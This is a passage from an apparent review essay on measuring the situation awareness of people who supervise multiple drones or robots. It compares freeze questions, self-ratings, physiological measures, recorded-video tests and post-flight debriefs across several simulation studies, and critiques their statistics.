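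Endsley argues that self-ratings mainly reflect confidence and workload. In one study that Moens and colleagues cite, participants answered factual questions and rated how sure they were of each answer. Higher SART scores went with greater confidence but less accurate answers. Other studies found that SART scores rose with ratings of task load, even though the SART formula subtracts demand. This may be because people who are working hard also rate their concentration highly, which adds to the supply term. Success can also inflate the ratings, as Endsley suspected in the AMRAAM missile trial.

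Endsley attributes the low correlation between SART and the factual questions to SART's low validity, but unreliable factual questions would also weaken the correlation. Still, when an operator says they knew where all the drones were and then marks half of them in the wrong place, the marks are better evidence than the self-rating of what they could report.

A confidence rating for each answer, as Edgar and colleagues use, is more informative than a general SART score for finding overconfident supervisors, because it shows which facts they are wrong about without realizing it. If a study includes SART, the order of the questionnaires matters, because operators who have just failed to answer six questions about batteries may rate themselves lower than they would have a few minutes earlier.

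### Eye movements and other physiological measures

*Situation Awareness Based on Eye Movements in Relation to the Task Environment* (De Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2019) proposes measuring situation awareness without questions, by comparing where people look with what is happening on the display at that moment. It lists six problems with freeze questions, including that they interrupt the task and rely on what people can remember and put into words.

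In a test of an eye-tracking measure, 86 people watched six dials for about ten minutes and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Every 90 seconds, the screen went blank and participants wrote down the state of the dials. The eye-tracking score was the percentage of threshold crossings during which the person glanced at the right dial. Across participants, this score correlated at 0.78 with the percentage of crossings they detected, while answers to the freeze questions were only weakly related to performance.

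The 0.78 is less impressive than it seems, because people can hardly detect a crossing on a dial they are not looking at. The task also gave people little to understand or predict, so it mostly tested perception, whereas a drone supervisor has to work out what the readings mean.

In her review, Endsley found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, and none of the 11 studies of intrusiveness showed harm. The evidence on interruption is reasonably reassuring, but the conclusion about memory is harder to accept because Gonzalez and Wimisberg did find such a link when the display was hidden. Post-task questions don't interrupt the task, but memory is a more serious concern for them.

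Other physiological measures show some promise. *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 articles that compared such measures with direct tests of awareness. Measures of deliberate eye movements, such as how often and how long people looked at something, were related to awareness scores in some of the studies. Results for heart measurements were mixed. All the studies of electrical activity in the brain (EEG) had positive results, but there were too few for a firm conclusion.

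Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, combined sensors for eye movements, brain activity, brain oxygen levels, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. (The second author is Tristan Endsley, not Mica Endsley.) Thirty-one people managed a simulated aircraft's fuel, radio, warning lights and unreliable autopilot for 24 minutes. The simulation froze 12 times, and each time participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions from a bank of 91.

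The researchers then tried to predict the scores from the sensor data. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, their models reached 0.36 for the total score, 0.26 for projection, 0.14 for perception and 0.00 for comprehension. The questions may be part of the problem, since people can get many of six yes-or-no questions right by guessing. Even so, a drone company could not rely on predictions this weak to tell whether a supervisor had understood a problem.

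Researchers also need answers to the factual questions to train and check the sensor-based models. For now, the sensors may be most useful alongside post-task questions, to help explain wrong answers.

### The reviews of 2026

Moens and colleagues covered 14 systematic reviews, which together contained at least 477 separate studies and 38 tools for measuring awareness. Besides factual questions, self-ratings and physiological measures, the tools included ratings by observers, which are common in health care. The researchers recommend SAGAT as the current best practice, and advise at least two or three freezes per scenario instead of questions only at the end. They also recommend 10 to 15 questions per freeze, no freeze in the first three minutes, and three to six minutes between freezes, which would leave room for two freezes in an eight-minute drone mission.

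Moens and colleagues do not independently confirm Endsley's conclusions because, as they acknowledge, all the evidence they present for SAGAT's validity comes from her reviews, although those reviews draw on more than 200 studies by many different researchers. Their advice against asking only at the end therefore adds little to the 20 studies she had already counted. They also note that published studies may use better questions than unpublished ones, which would make SAGAT look more sensitive than it is in ordinary use.

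There is much less evidence about reliability, or how consistent the scores are. In one study of nursing students, a standard measure of consistency ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Ghaderi, Esmaeili and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers*, assessed 15 instruments and recommended none as the most suitable. They evaluated five studies of SAGAT but couldn't combine the results because each study asked different questions.

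In drone studies too, evidence that one set of questions works does not show that another set will, even if both are called SAGAT. Moens and colleagues recommend that researchers always publish their questions, document any changes to the procedure and assess how those changes affect the results. For a team that can't use freezes, this means reporting when the mission stopped, how soon the questions began and which moment they covered.

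*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (Yuan, Zhao and Jia, 2026) combined 265 results from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024. The review also found a moderate positive association between awareness and performance. Of the seven influences on awareness it examined, the type of task had the strongest association with awareness. This is a good reason to be careful about applying averages from cockpits, cars and operating rooms to someone supervising eight drones.

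## Simulation experiments with several vehicles

The nearest precedent for questioning a drone supervisor only after the mission is a missile experiment by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007). In it, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles, which an operator can send to a new target in mid-flight. The operators answered SAGAT questions only at the end of two trials. The researchers also measured awareness while the missiles were flying, and those measures were more sensitive than the SAGAT questions.

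The simulator had a chat window through which a researcher could question operators in real time. Cummings explains in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* that this is fairly natural because Navy ships already use chat. She describes the operator's main task as following the missiles on a map and redirecting them as the fighting changed. A typed question probably interrupts that work about as much as a message from a colleague.

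The result agrees with Endsley's review, where end-of-trial questions were less sensitive, but here too the live measures may have benefited from more answers. Operators with more missiles were also busier, which could have slowed their replies to chat messages regardless of how much they knew.

With 16 missiles, the operators had significantly lower awareness and performed significantly worse on three measures. Cummings and Guerlain compared this with air traffic control, where controllers handling 17 aircraft perform worse than those handling 10 or 11. They also concluded that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time. That threshold may be more useful to drone companies than the number of missiles, because a drone that needs help every minute takes far more of its supervisor's time than a missile that needs one new target.

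Operators can also struggle with small fleets. In *Situation Awareness in Multiple UAV Control*, participants monitored one or two drones under three levels of automation. They made more errors and had lower situation awareness with two drones, while the level of automation made no significant difference. The researchers analyzed performance and preference ratings from questionnaires completed after each run and after the whole simulation. These ratings were collected at the same point as post-task questions, but their content seems closer to SART. Participants who realized they had made more mistakes with two drones had a reason to give lower ratings, regardless of what they had known during the run.

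*Single operator control of multiple uninhabited air vehicles situational awareness requirement* (Sebalj, 2008, Naval Postgraduate School) measured accuracy more directly. Participants supervised four simulated drones and sent them to investigate ground targets, with or without an extra display giving an overview of the drones' positions. The overview helped them judge more accurately which drone was closest to a target that needed another look, but it did not help them reassign the drones faster. A study that measured only speed would therefore not have shown the benefit.

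### Three studies that paused the simulation

More recent experiments with several vehicles have tended to use freezes or self-ratings, so their evidence about post-task questions is indirect. Three used freezes. *FleetScape* tested drone pilots with fleets of three sizes, Wattearachchi and colleagues tested people guiding a swarm of robots, and *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) had people supervise two self-driving ground vehicles on a simulated search mission over rough terrain.

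| | *FleetScape* | Wattearachchi and colleagues | Dallas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones | 20 simulated robots, not drones | 2 simulated ground vehicles |
| Participants | 6 experienced drone pilots | 31 people | 66 people recruited at two universities |
| Freezes | 3 in each 7-minute mission | 2 in each 5-minute task | 5 in each trial |
| Questions per freeze | 6 | 14 | 6 (3 per vehicle) |
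| Missions per person | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Answers per person | 54 | 168 | 60 |

Participants in the robot study answered by far the most questions, one for every 11 seconds they spent supervising, compared with one for every 23 seconds in *FleetScape*. Its two freezes in five minutes were also more than Moens and colleagues recommend.

None of the three studies included missions without freezes for comparison, so all their performance results come from people who were interrupted and expected questions.

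Wattearachchi and colleagues could have asked 14 questions once, at the end of each task, and still had 84 answers per person. Ending each task at an unpredictable moment would have avoided interrupting the work. But the tasks would then have differed in length, and the researchers judged performance by where the robots were after five minutes.

### Five, ten and fifteen drones

*FleetScape* is the most useful of the three for drone supervision because its participants were drone pilots and it varied the size of the fleet. Five of the six participants held a Singapore pilot license, and the sixth had eight years' experience of drone photography. Their drones had seven minutes to photograph 18 surfaces on five buildings, following 532 inspection points.

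At each freeze, the pilots answered three questions about the mission and three about the drones. The mission questions were which buildings had drones working on them, how many buildings had at least one finished surface, and which building the drones would finish next. The drone questions were how many drones had stopped working automatically, why each had stopped, and how many more were likely to stop within a minute. The table gives the average scores, where 1 is perfect, along with the pilots' ratings of their own awareness and workload.

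| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission, Level 1 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Mission, Level 2 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Mission, Level 3 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Drones, Level 1 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Drones, Level 2 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Drones, Level 3 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Self-rated awareness (short SART, −5 to 13) | 7.67 | 6.1 | 4.83 |
| Self-rated workload (Bedford scale, 1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |

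The average of the three drone scores fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. The average mission score fell only from 0.76 to 0.70. The pilots therefore seem to have kept a reasonable idea of how the inspection was going while losing track of which drones were in trouble, a difference that a single total for each fleet size would not have shown.

The researchers conclude that pilots can maintain situation awareness while supervising 5 to 10 drones, with a limit of around 10. The scores suggest a lower limit for keeping track of individual drones, because nearly all the decline had already occurred by 10 drones. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say the pilots' capacity to monitor drone status became saturated between 5 and 10 drones, which fits the scores better.

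The figure of 10 also matches an estimate the researchers made beforehand. They calculated that each drone would need the pilot about once every 263 seconds, for about 25 seconds on average. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10.6 drones, which they treat as an upper bound because real flights would bring delays and poorer video. The estimate covers only whether the pilot has time to deal with every drone, and a pilot with enough time could still not know which drone had stopped.

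Six pilots are too few to settle the question. *FleetScape* reports no significance tests, but a rough test using its published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the fall in the average drone score between 5 and 10 drones. This test ignores that the same pilots flew both fleets, and it picks out the largest of several changes, so the evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.02 would normally mean. The small change between 10 and 15 drones could easily be chance.

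Each score in the table is based on about 18 answers, from six pilots at three freezes. The mission projection scores of 0.78, 0.67 and 0.72 would correspond to 14, 12 and 13 good answers out of 18, so the apparent recovery with 15 drones could be due to a single answer. If the researchers had asked questions only after each mission, they would have had six answers per question for each fleet size, and one pilot could have changed a score by 17 percentage points.

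The partial-credit scoring also has a problem. The researchers scored four questions with the Jaccard index, which compares lists, but two of those questions ask for a number. It is unclear how many points a pilot received for answering "three" when four drones had stopped.

The preset freezes made the three fleet sizes easier to compare than random timing would have. However, each pilot had answered the same six questions 12 times by the end, including the practice session. Pilots could therefore have kept a running count of stopped drones, which a real supervisor might not do, and scored higher than they would in ordinary work.

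Larger fleets also had more failures. The simulator produced about 0.4 GPS errors per drone in each mission, or about two with 5 drones and six with 15. This is realistic, but it means that the experiment cannot separate the difficulty of watching more drones from the difficulty of handling more emergencies. The order of the missions may also have had a small effect. The researchers used only three orders, twice each, although six pilots were enough to cover all six possible orders. In the three they used, a 15-drone mission either came first or followed a 10-drone mission.

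The pilots described changing their approach as the fleet grew. With 5 drones, one adjusted routes to finish the smaller buildings first. With 15, the same pilot concentrated on keeping the drones safe and had little attention left for improving the plan. Another repeatedly ran through a mental checklist of buildings, audio alerts and batteries. These comments help explain the scores, because a pilot who looks at a drone only after an alert has less reason to know its condition beforehand.

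Performance declined less than awareness of the drones. Each drone covered an average of 39.6 inspection points in the 5-drone missions, 38.2 in the 10-drone missions and 32.1 in the 15-drone missions. The researchers connect the drop at 15 drones with the pilots' move to reacting only when something went wrong, but the drones may simply have been running out of surfaces to photograph. If no point counted twice, 15 drones covered about 480 of the 532 points. Drones that have to cross the city for the last few surfaces will cover fewer points each, however well their pilot is following them.

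### Do better-informed operators get better results?

Wattearachchi and colleagues had enough participants to examine this question. The robots in their study searched for a target by themselves, and the operator could push nearby robots in a chosen direction or mark areas for them to avoid. The researchers measured performance by the distance between the target and the center of the group of surviving robots when time ran out. In the second round of tasks, people with higher SAGAT scores got their robots closer, with a correlation of −0.61 between score and distance. (The correlation is negative because a shorter distance is better.)

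With 31 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.33 to −0.79, and is probably nearer the weaker end. Each person did three tasks and then repeated them, and the researchers concentrated on the second round partly because it had more significant correlations. Choosing results this way exaggerates them, as Bakdash and colleagues showed for the averages in Endsley's review.

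Level 1 and Level 3 scores correlated most strongly with distance (−0.64 and −0.60), and Level 2 scores correlated more weakly (−0.32). The paper gives −0.57 for Level 1 elsewhere, apparently for the same comparison, so small differences between the levels are not worth interpreting. Wattearachchi and colleagues conclude that designers should improve how the interface shows the positions of the robots and the target.

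That advice may be sensible, but good performance could also lead to high scores by making the questions easier. Suppose that 18 of the 20 robots have gathered around the target by the time of the freeze. The operator can mark a few neighboring squares on the grid and get nearly all the positions right. An operator whose robots are scattered across the whole area has a much harder question, even if they have been watching just as carefully. The researchers could check this by comparing operators whose robots were about equally scattered at the freeze.

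The same problem would affect post-task questions about drones, because an operator who has kept every drone out of trouble has no failures to remember.

The SAGAT scores look less informative when the two rounds are compared. When hazards appeared in random places, the median distance from the target improved from 7.8 meters in the first round to 2.5 in the second. When hazards moved across the map, it worsened from 2.4 meters to 9.5. Both changes were significant, but the total SAGAT score did not change significantly between rounds for any of the study's three kinds of hazard. Either awareness had little to do with these changes in performance, or the total was not sensitive enough to reflect them. Luck in how the robots searched might also explain some of the changes in distance.

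### Detecting the effect of training

If factual questions are useful for training drone supervisors, scores should rise as people get better at the job. Dallas and colleagues examined this with their two ground vehicles. The vehicles drove themselves and prompted the participant to take over the driving when they met an obstacle they could not handle. Participants also checked whether the vehicles had correctly identified target objects, and counted items in photographs as a distracting second task.

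After a first trial, each participant reviewed four events from it with the experimenter and then did a second trial on a different map. A third of the participants saw the events in a replay that highlighted hazards and showed when each vehicle was driving itself. Another third watched a plain screen recording, and the rest only heard a description of what they had done.

The simulation froze at five preset points in each trial. Each time, participants answered one question at each level of situation awareness for each vehicle, so the maximum score was 30. The average score rose from 22 in the first trial to 24 in the second (p = 0.05), while task performance improved much more clearly. The three kinds of review did not differ significantly in their effect on either measure.

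Dallas and colleagues say they used a paired test for the two-point gain, which compares each person's scores in the two trials. But they report 130 degrees of freedom, which is correct for a test that assumes different people did each trial. A paired test with 66 people has 65. The mistake probably made the improvement look less certain than it was. If people's scores in the two trials had a correlation of 0.5, the correct p-value would be below 0.01.

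Even if the improvement were certain, it would not show that the reviews worked, because every participant had a review. As the researchers acknowledge, people may have done better simply because they had already driven the simulator for a quarter of an hour and answered 30 questions about it. The trials may also have differed in difficulty, since the vehicles needed about 13 minutes to cross the first map without stopping and about 9 minutes to cross the second.

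Among the 28 people who had scored below average in the first trial, scores rose by an average of 72% with the highlighted replay, 42% with the spoken description and 22% with the screen recording. Dallas and colleagues conclude that the replay particularly helps people who start with poor awareness, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.10). Percentages also make gains look larger for people who start low. A six-point gain is a 75% improvement for a participant who starts at 8 points, but only 30% for one who starts at 20.

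The participants were 24 years old on average and only had to know how to drive. Such a sample is reasonable for comparing ways to train beginners, but it is less informative about experienced supervisors, who have less to learn and may already score close to the maximum. Adding up the answers for both vehicles also hides how a participant's knowledge was split between them, which a trainer would want to know. Somebody who knew everything about one vehicle and nothing about the other would score 15, the same as somebody who knew half the answers about each.

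### What self-ratings missed

A NASA experiment in 2024 shows why it is risky to replace factual questions with self-ratings. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified drone pilots supervise four simulated drones that were mapping a wildfire. Each pilot flew two 15-minute missions without a software assistant and two with one that reported changes in risk and recommended responses. In one type of mission, a drone's battery drained unusually fast, and in the other, the weather reduced visibility for all four drones. The pilots completed SART after every mission.

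| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average SART score (−14 to 46) | 27.40 | 27.25 |
| Pilots who responded to the battery fault | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pilots who responded to the loss of visibility | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The average self-rating was almost identical in the two conditions, although eight of the ten pilots did nothing about the battery fault when they had no assistant. If the assistant had made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Dulchinos and colleagues report that most of the pilots had not noticed the fault, and suggest that SART may not be sensitive enough for this kind of work.

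The likely explanation is that a pilot who believes all four batteries are fine has no reason to give a low rating for understanding. The response times have a similar limitation because they exclude pilots who did not respond. Pilots without the assistant took an average of 78 seconds to respond to the battery fault, but only two of them responded.

A question such as "Which drones, if any, have an unusual battery problem?" would have been a better test than SART and would have helped the researchers interpret the pilots' actions. A pilot who did nothing may have seen the fault and judged that the drone could still finish. A pilot with the assistant could have accepted its recommendation without understanding what was wrong. The researchers would also have had to ask about other kinds of problem, so that the pilots did not watch only the batteries.

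The pilots did express a preference when the researchers asked a more specific question. After each pair of missions, they rated whether the control station gave them enough awareness to deal with unplanned events. The average was 4.7 out of 5 with the assistant and 4.0 without it (p = 0.045). The assistant's warnings may have made pilots realize how easily they could miss something. Still, this was one significant result among many comparisons in a study of ten people, so it might not replicate.

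*FleetScape* reported the reverse pattern. Its pilots' self-ratings kept falling as the fleet grew from 10 to 15 drones, but their average score on the questions about drones hardly changed. Their workload ratings kept rising, so the pilots may have felt less aware because they were working harder. Or they may really have lost awareness of things that the six questions did not cover.

Wattearachchi and colleagues report a correlation of −0.51 between SART and SAGAT scores and interpret it as agreement between the two measures. Higher scores mean better awareness on both, so a negative correlation means that people who knew more tended to rate their awareness lower. The minus sign could be a misprint, because they also write that people with higher SAGAT scores reported higher awareness. SART scores were not significantly related to how close the robots got to the target.

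The Cranfield study, *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, also relied on SART, although its participants answered factual questions as well. Eighteen postgraduates and research staff monitored a single self-driving car or a single drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. They watched camera feeds, wore a vest that vibrated to show each hazard's direction, or did both. The screens were off when they wore only the vest.

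In the drone trials, the average SART score was 16.0 with the cameras alone and 21.5 with the vest alone. Participants rated each item out of 10 instead of 7, so these scores are not comparable with NASA's. The researchers conclude that the vest alone is sufficient for hazard awareness, but about 3.3 of the 5.5 extra points came from lower ratings of how demanding the situation was, and only about 2 from higher ratings of understanding. A person with no screens to watch may find the situation less demanding simply because there is less to take in. Across the car and drone trials together, the vest alone did not significantly improve the understanding ratings.

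The experiment also involved only one vehicle at a time, and encounters began after about ten seconds of travel. It therefore cannot show whether a vest would help someone supervise several drones for an hour, or whether that person could tell which drone a vibration referred to.

The researchers used SART because they considered freezes impractical in such brief trials. However, factual questions can be asked without interrupting a trial, and the participants answered some after each encounter. They pressed a key and said how many hazards had approached, from which positions and in what order. The program that launched the hazards determined the correct answers, but the paper does not report how accurate the participants were. The 324 sets of answers, from 18 people completing 18 trials each, could have shown whether people wearing the vest knew where the hazards were or only felt better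 informed.

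## Recorded missions, working drone crews and debriefs

The participants in the Cranfield experiment watched their vehicle but could not control it. Four of the 18 had used the simulation software before. According to *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, the researchers kept these four because experience was not expected to matter for a task that involved only observing and reporting. Researchers who need only observers can replace the simulator with a video, which lets them recruit people online and show everyone the same events.

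### Videos that stop for questions

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, used videos to study how drones should explain their decisions. They recorded simulated search missions on the control screen of an emergency-response system called DroneResponse, which displays a map and a video feed from each of four drones. In each 90-second recording, one or two drones changed what they were doing and explained why. A drone might report mist, for example, and start flying lower and slower. Some explanations were wrong. In one video, a drone followed an object it had mistaken for a person.

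The researchers froze the video after an explanation. Viewers then described in writing what was happening and answered multiple-choice questions about the conditions, the drones' speed and altitude, and whether the drones had acted appropriately. The analysis covered 78 online workers without drone expertise, who each watched one video and in effect answered final-state questions, and seven people with drone experience, who watched all five videos.

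| What the drones reported | Online workers' average score |
|---|---|
| One event, correctly | 62.5% |
| One event that had not happened | 23% |
| Two events, both correctly | 49% |
| Two events, one of them false, with short explanations | 39.5% |
| Two events, one of them false, with detailed explanations | 32% |

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang attribute the low scores for false reports to automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests despite evidence against it. Five of the seven experienced viewers also believed that the drone had found a person. But the video itself may also have lowered the scores. Of the online workers' 15 comments about trouble recognizing objects in the video feeds, 10 concerned this recording. Viewers who cannot make out an object can do little but rely on the drone's report. The correct single report was also about mist, not a person, so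 the two videos differed in more than the accuracy of the report.

The researchers recommend short explanations when several things happen at once. Of the viewers given short explanations, 64% understood both events, compared with 48% of those given detailed ones. Each video had only about 16 viewers, so the margin of error on that difference is about 34 percentage points. The researchers also discarded 31 responses as vague or irrelevant, a sensible precaution with paid online workers. But someone who had lost track of the mission might well give a vague answer, so the exclusions may have raised the scores.

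Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report sUAS Performance Results from Phase I*, used a similar procedure as part of a comparison of eight small drones for the US Army. Viewers watched a recorded flight by a single drone, and the video paused for SAGAT questions. The researchers classified each piece of information as undetected, detected or comprehended, and weighted it by its importance for flying, navigating or spotting hazards. They then applied two theoretical models of awareness to the results.

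The team reported results for only two drones. In the first model, the average overall score was 0.23 for one drone and 0.27 for the other, with standard deviations of 0.60 and 0.53. Detecting such a small difference reliably would take about 3,000 viewers per drone, and the team did not rank one above the other. The scores are also hard to interpret, because a score of 0.23 does not mean that viewers answered 23% of the questions correctly, or show which facts they missed.

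### What watching leaves out

Operators know some things about a mission because they gave the commands. A supervisor who has just sent drone 3 to a bridge's seventh pier knows where it is going, while someone watching a recording has to work this out from the map. DroneResponse's design lets operators suspend or change a drone's autonomous behavior, but people watching the videos could do neither. They also couldn't zoom in or open a drone's status panel, so they may have missed facts that they would have looked up if they had been in control.

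Watching is easier in other ways. Viewers have no drones to rescue and can give the screen their full attention, and 90 seconds is too short to get bored. A recording could therefore produce higher or lower scores than the real job, depending on the task.

Viewers are also not responsible for what happens. In the video where a drone requested manual control to prevent a crash, six of the seven experienced viewers noticed the failure and said they would have taken over. A supervisor on duty would also have had to decide whether the other three drones could safely go unwatched in the meantime. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang acknowledge that the lack of interaction limits their results and planned an interactive study.

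When everyone watches the same recorded mission, each question has the same correct answer for all of them. In interactive experiments, the questions can be easier for some people than for others. In Wattearachchi and colleagues' robot study, for example, people who performed well may have had easier questions because their robots were close together. Recordings are therefore useful for trying out questions or checking whether people can read a new display, but they are a poor guide to how much a working supervisor knows. A researcher could measure the difference between supervising and watching by having one person supervise a mission while another watches the same screen, then asking both the same questions when the mission stops.

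### Wing's pilots and their simulated fleet

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that was closer to the real job. Researchers at Oregon State University worked with Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, to test Wing's pilots at one of its training facilities. Wing's simulator generated the deliveries, and the pilots followed them on the company's existing interface. A second screen showed real crewed aircraft over the Dallas-Fort Worth area, to which the team added simulated aircraft that came close to the drones. Seven pilots took part, but the researchers excluded one because the simulator had the wrong settings.

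The researchers varied the number of drones and the number of "nests", the sites where drones take off and land. Each pilot completed two one-hour trials on the same day. The first had 10 or 24 nests and about 30 drones in the air. The second always had 24 nests and many more drones.

| | 10 nests, fewer drones | 24 nests, fewer drones | 24 nests, more drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
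| Average number of drones in flight | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Most drones in flight | 33 | 32 | 96 |
| Correct answers | 50 of 54 (92.59%) | 50 of 54 (92.59%) | 104 of 108 (96.30%) |

In each trial, the pilots answered the same three questions in each of six ten-minute segments, for a total of 18. One question was which aircraft in the outer part of the display was the most erratic (Level 2). The other two were whether the pilot expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes and whether its operability would change in the next two minutes (Level 3). There were no Level 1 questions. The pilots answered while the simulation continued, so the method was closer to SPAM than to SAGAT or post-task questions.

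Adams and colleagues conclude that the pilots had very good awareness, and that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make a pilot perform worse. That is a strong conclusion to draw from six pilots who all supervised the larger fleet second, when they had already practiced. The planned emergencies also included no drone malfunctions, so pilots did not have more malfunctions to handle when they supervised more drones.

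Phase I was meant to provide a baseline. In Phase II, the researchers planned to vary factors they expected to make the job harder, such as the size and geography of the delivery area. No report on Phase II appears to have come out by early December 2026. *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues, 2025), a three-page conference paper by members of the same team, is about modeling workload.

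### Why the scores were so high

A test has a ceiling effect when nearly everyone gets nearly every question right. Scores have no room to rise, so the test cannot distinguish good awareness from excellent awareness. It can also miss a decline in awareness if most of the questions are so easy that people with poor awareness would still get them right.

Wing's pilots could have answered most of the questions correctly with very little knowledge. In four of the six segments, the researchers accepted any aircraft on the display as the "most erratic", because none was a threat. In the other two, they also accepted any aircraft if the threatening one had not yet appeared. In the segment with a single threat, that aircraft appeared on average 28 seconds after the question. The correct answer to the Level 3 questions was nearly always "no". A pilot who named any visible aircraft and answered "no"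 to everything else would have got at least 14 of the 18 questions (78%) right.

The pilots gave 12 wrong answers, four in each condition. None came from the routine segments or the segment with a single threat, and three came from the segment with two threats. The other nine must have come from the weather segment, in which the researchers replaced the weather report with a worse one and expected the pilots to pause deliveries.

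In the first trials, four of the six pilots gave a wrong answer to the first Level 3 question after the weather changed, although the new weather report had been on the screen for more than two minutes. Three of those four also got the next one wrong, three and a half minutes later. Together, the six pilots answered 5 of these 12 questions correctly (42%), while their overall score in those trials was 92.59%. With the larger fleet, they answered 10 of the 12 corresponding questions correctly. Adams and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning, which is plausible because the pilots had already been through one weather change that day.

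The display may have contributed to these mistakes. Wing's usual weather tools show live conditions, which the researchers could not alter, so they showed pilots a coded airport report on a slide instead. In their example, the wind rose from 12 to 22 knots, which changed "16012KT" to "17022KT" in a line of similar codes. Pilots might have noticed the change sooner with their usual tools.

The scoring of the weather questions also mixed what pilots knew with what they had done. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the pilot had already paused deliveries and answered "no". A pilot who had just noticed the wind and answered "yes", meaning that they were about to pause deliveries, would have been marked wrong despite correctly predicting their own next action.

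Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes an *MIT Technology Review* profile of Trevor Wischnewsky, who supervises up to ten delivery drones at a time for Flytrex. Weather is the most common hazard in his work, and he once brought a drone back because the wind picked up seconds after takeoff. For a company like Wing or Flytrex, the warning in the 42% is more useful than the reassurance in the 92.59%.

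A high score may reflect easy questions, good displays that make the important facts obvious, or a job so narrow that there is little to know. Wing's pilots do not assign deliveries or steer drones. They can pause further departures or, very rarely, order drones to land immediately. The researchers left out the landing order to concentrate on monitoring and first responses and to reduce variability. The pilots rated their workload as low. If their main responsibility is to watch for crewed aircraft and bad weather, they may not need to know where each of 76 drones is.

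These explanations can be tested separately. If people who have not seen the mission also score well, the questions are too easy. If scores fall sharply when the displays are hidden, the pilots were relying on the displays. A goal-directed task analysis can show whether the job requires knowledge that the questions did not cover. The researchers also recorded how long pilots took to answer, but they reported only accuracy in their awareness results. Response times might have revealed differences that the near-perfect scores did not.

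Supervising fewer aircraft can be harder when the operator has a wider range of tasks. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a later simulation in which certified pilots each supervised four large firefighting aircraft, giving them commands, answering radio calls and keeping the aircraft away from other traffic. The pilots managed overall, but their performance got worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two entered the airspace at the same time from distant places.

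### Tests that cannot be paused

Wing could have paused its simulator to ask questions, but nobody can pause real deliveries or a military field exercise. Green and colleagues recommend a separate test with pauses in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*. In the field, this test would last less than a day and could involve only some of the participants. Testers would control its mission more tightly than the main exercise, so they would know what was actually happening and could write suitable questions beforehand.

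The researchers do not think every system needs this much work. Validated self-ratings may be enough for equipment that might affect awareness but is not meant to improve it. For equipment meant to improve awareness, they recommend an objective test that compares operators using the new system with operators using the old one. A control station for several drones would normally need the objective test, because its main purpose is to tell the supervisor what the drones are doing.

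They also propose using the reports that soldiers already make during operations. Commanders list the facts they most need about the enemy and the surroundings, known as essential elements of information. If testers place 50 targets for a drone crew to find, they can count how many the crew reports and how many reports are correct, and time how long each report takes to reach the people who need it. In the bridge inspection, a company could similarly require supervisors to report every GPS failure, and it could then compare their messages with the drone's log.

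A message sent at 2:06 is good evidence of what the supervisor believed at that time, and later events can't change it. But the absence of a message is ambiguous, because a supervisor may notice a failure and fix it before reporting it. The messages will also contain little about what the supervisor expected to happen next. Green and colleagues stress that nobody has validated the idea, and that it would be harder to use in exercises where both sides can act freely.

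### Reconstructing what pilots believed

A debrief can cover more of the mission. In *Situation Awareness, Workload and Performance*, Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen describe a method for air combat that keeps SAGAT's three levels of situation awareness and its comparison of answers with ground truth, but moves the questions to an interview after the flight. The method combines these questions with the critical decision method, a way of interviewing people about important choices they made.

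The researchers first listed what a fighter pilot needs to know, such as the position, weapons and objectives of each aircraft. They drew the list from published research, and test pilots and combat-ready pilots helped to refine it. After a simulated mission, an instructor reconstructs the flight from cockpit video, flight paths, sensor tracks and weapon simulations, and pauses the reconstruction at each significant decision. The instructor then goes through the relevant items on the list:

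1. For Level 1, the pilot explains what they understood about the item at that moment, such as where an enemy aircraft was. The instructor compares the answer with the simulator's record.
2. For Level 2, the instructor asks what the item meant for the wider situation. Follow-up questions cover what information the pilot was looking for, what was missing and what they misread.
3. For Level 3, the pilot compares what they had expected with what happened.

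Each answer scores 1 if the pilot's understanding was accurate and 0 if it was not. In a drone debrief, the instructor could pause the recording when the supervisor sent drone 6 to another pier, and ask how much charge the supervisor thought it had and whether they expected it to finish. Through follow-up questions, the instructor might learn that the supervisor had read drone 5's battery by mistake, which a wrong answer on a form would not show.

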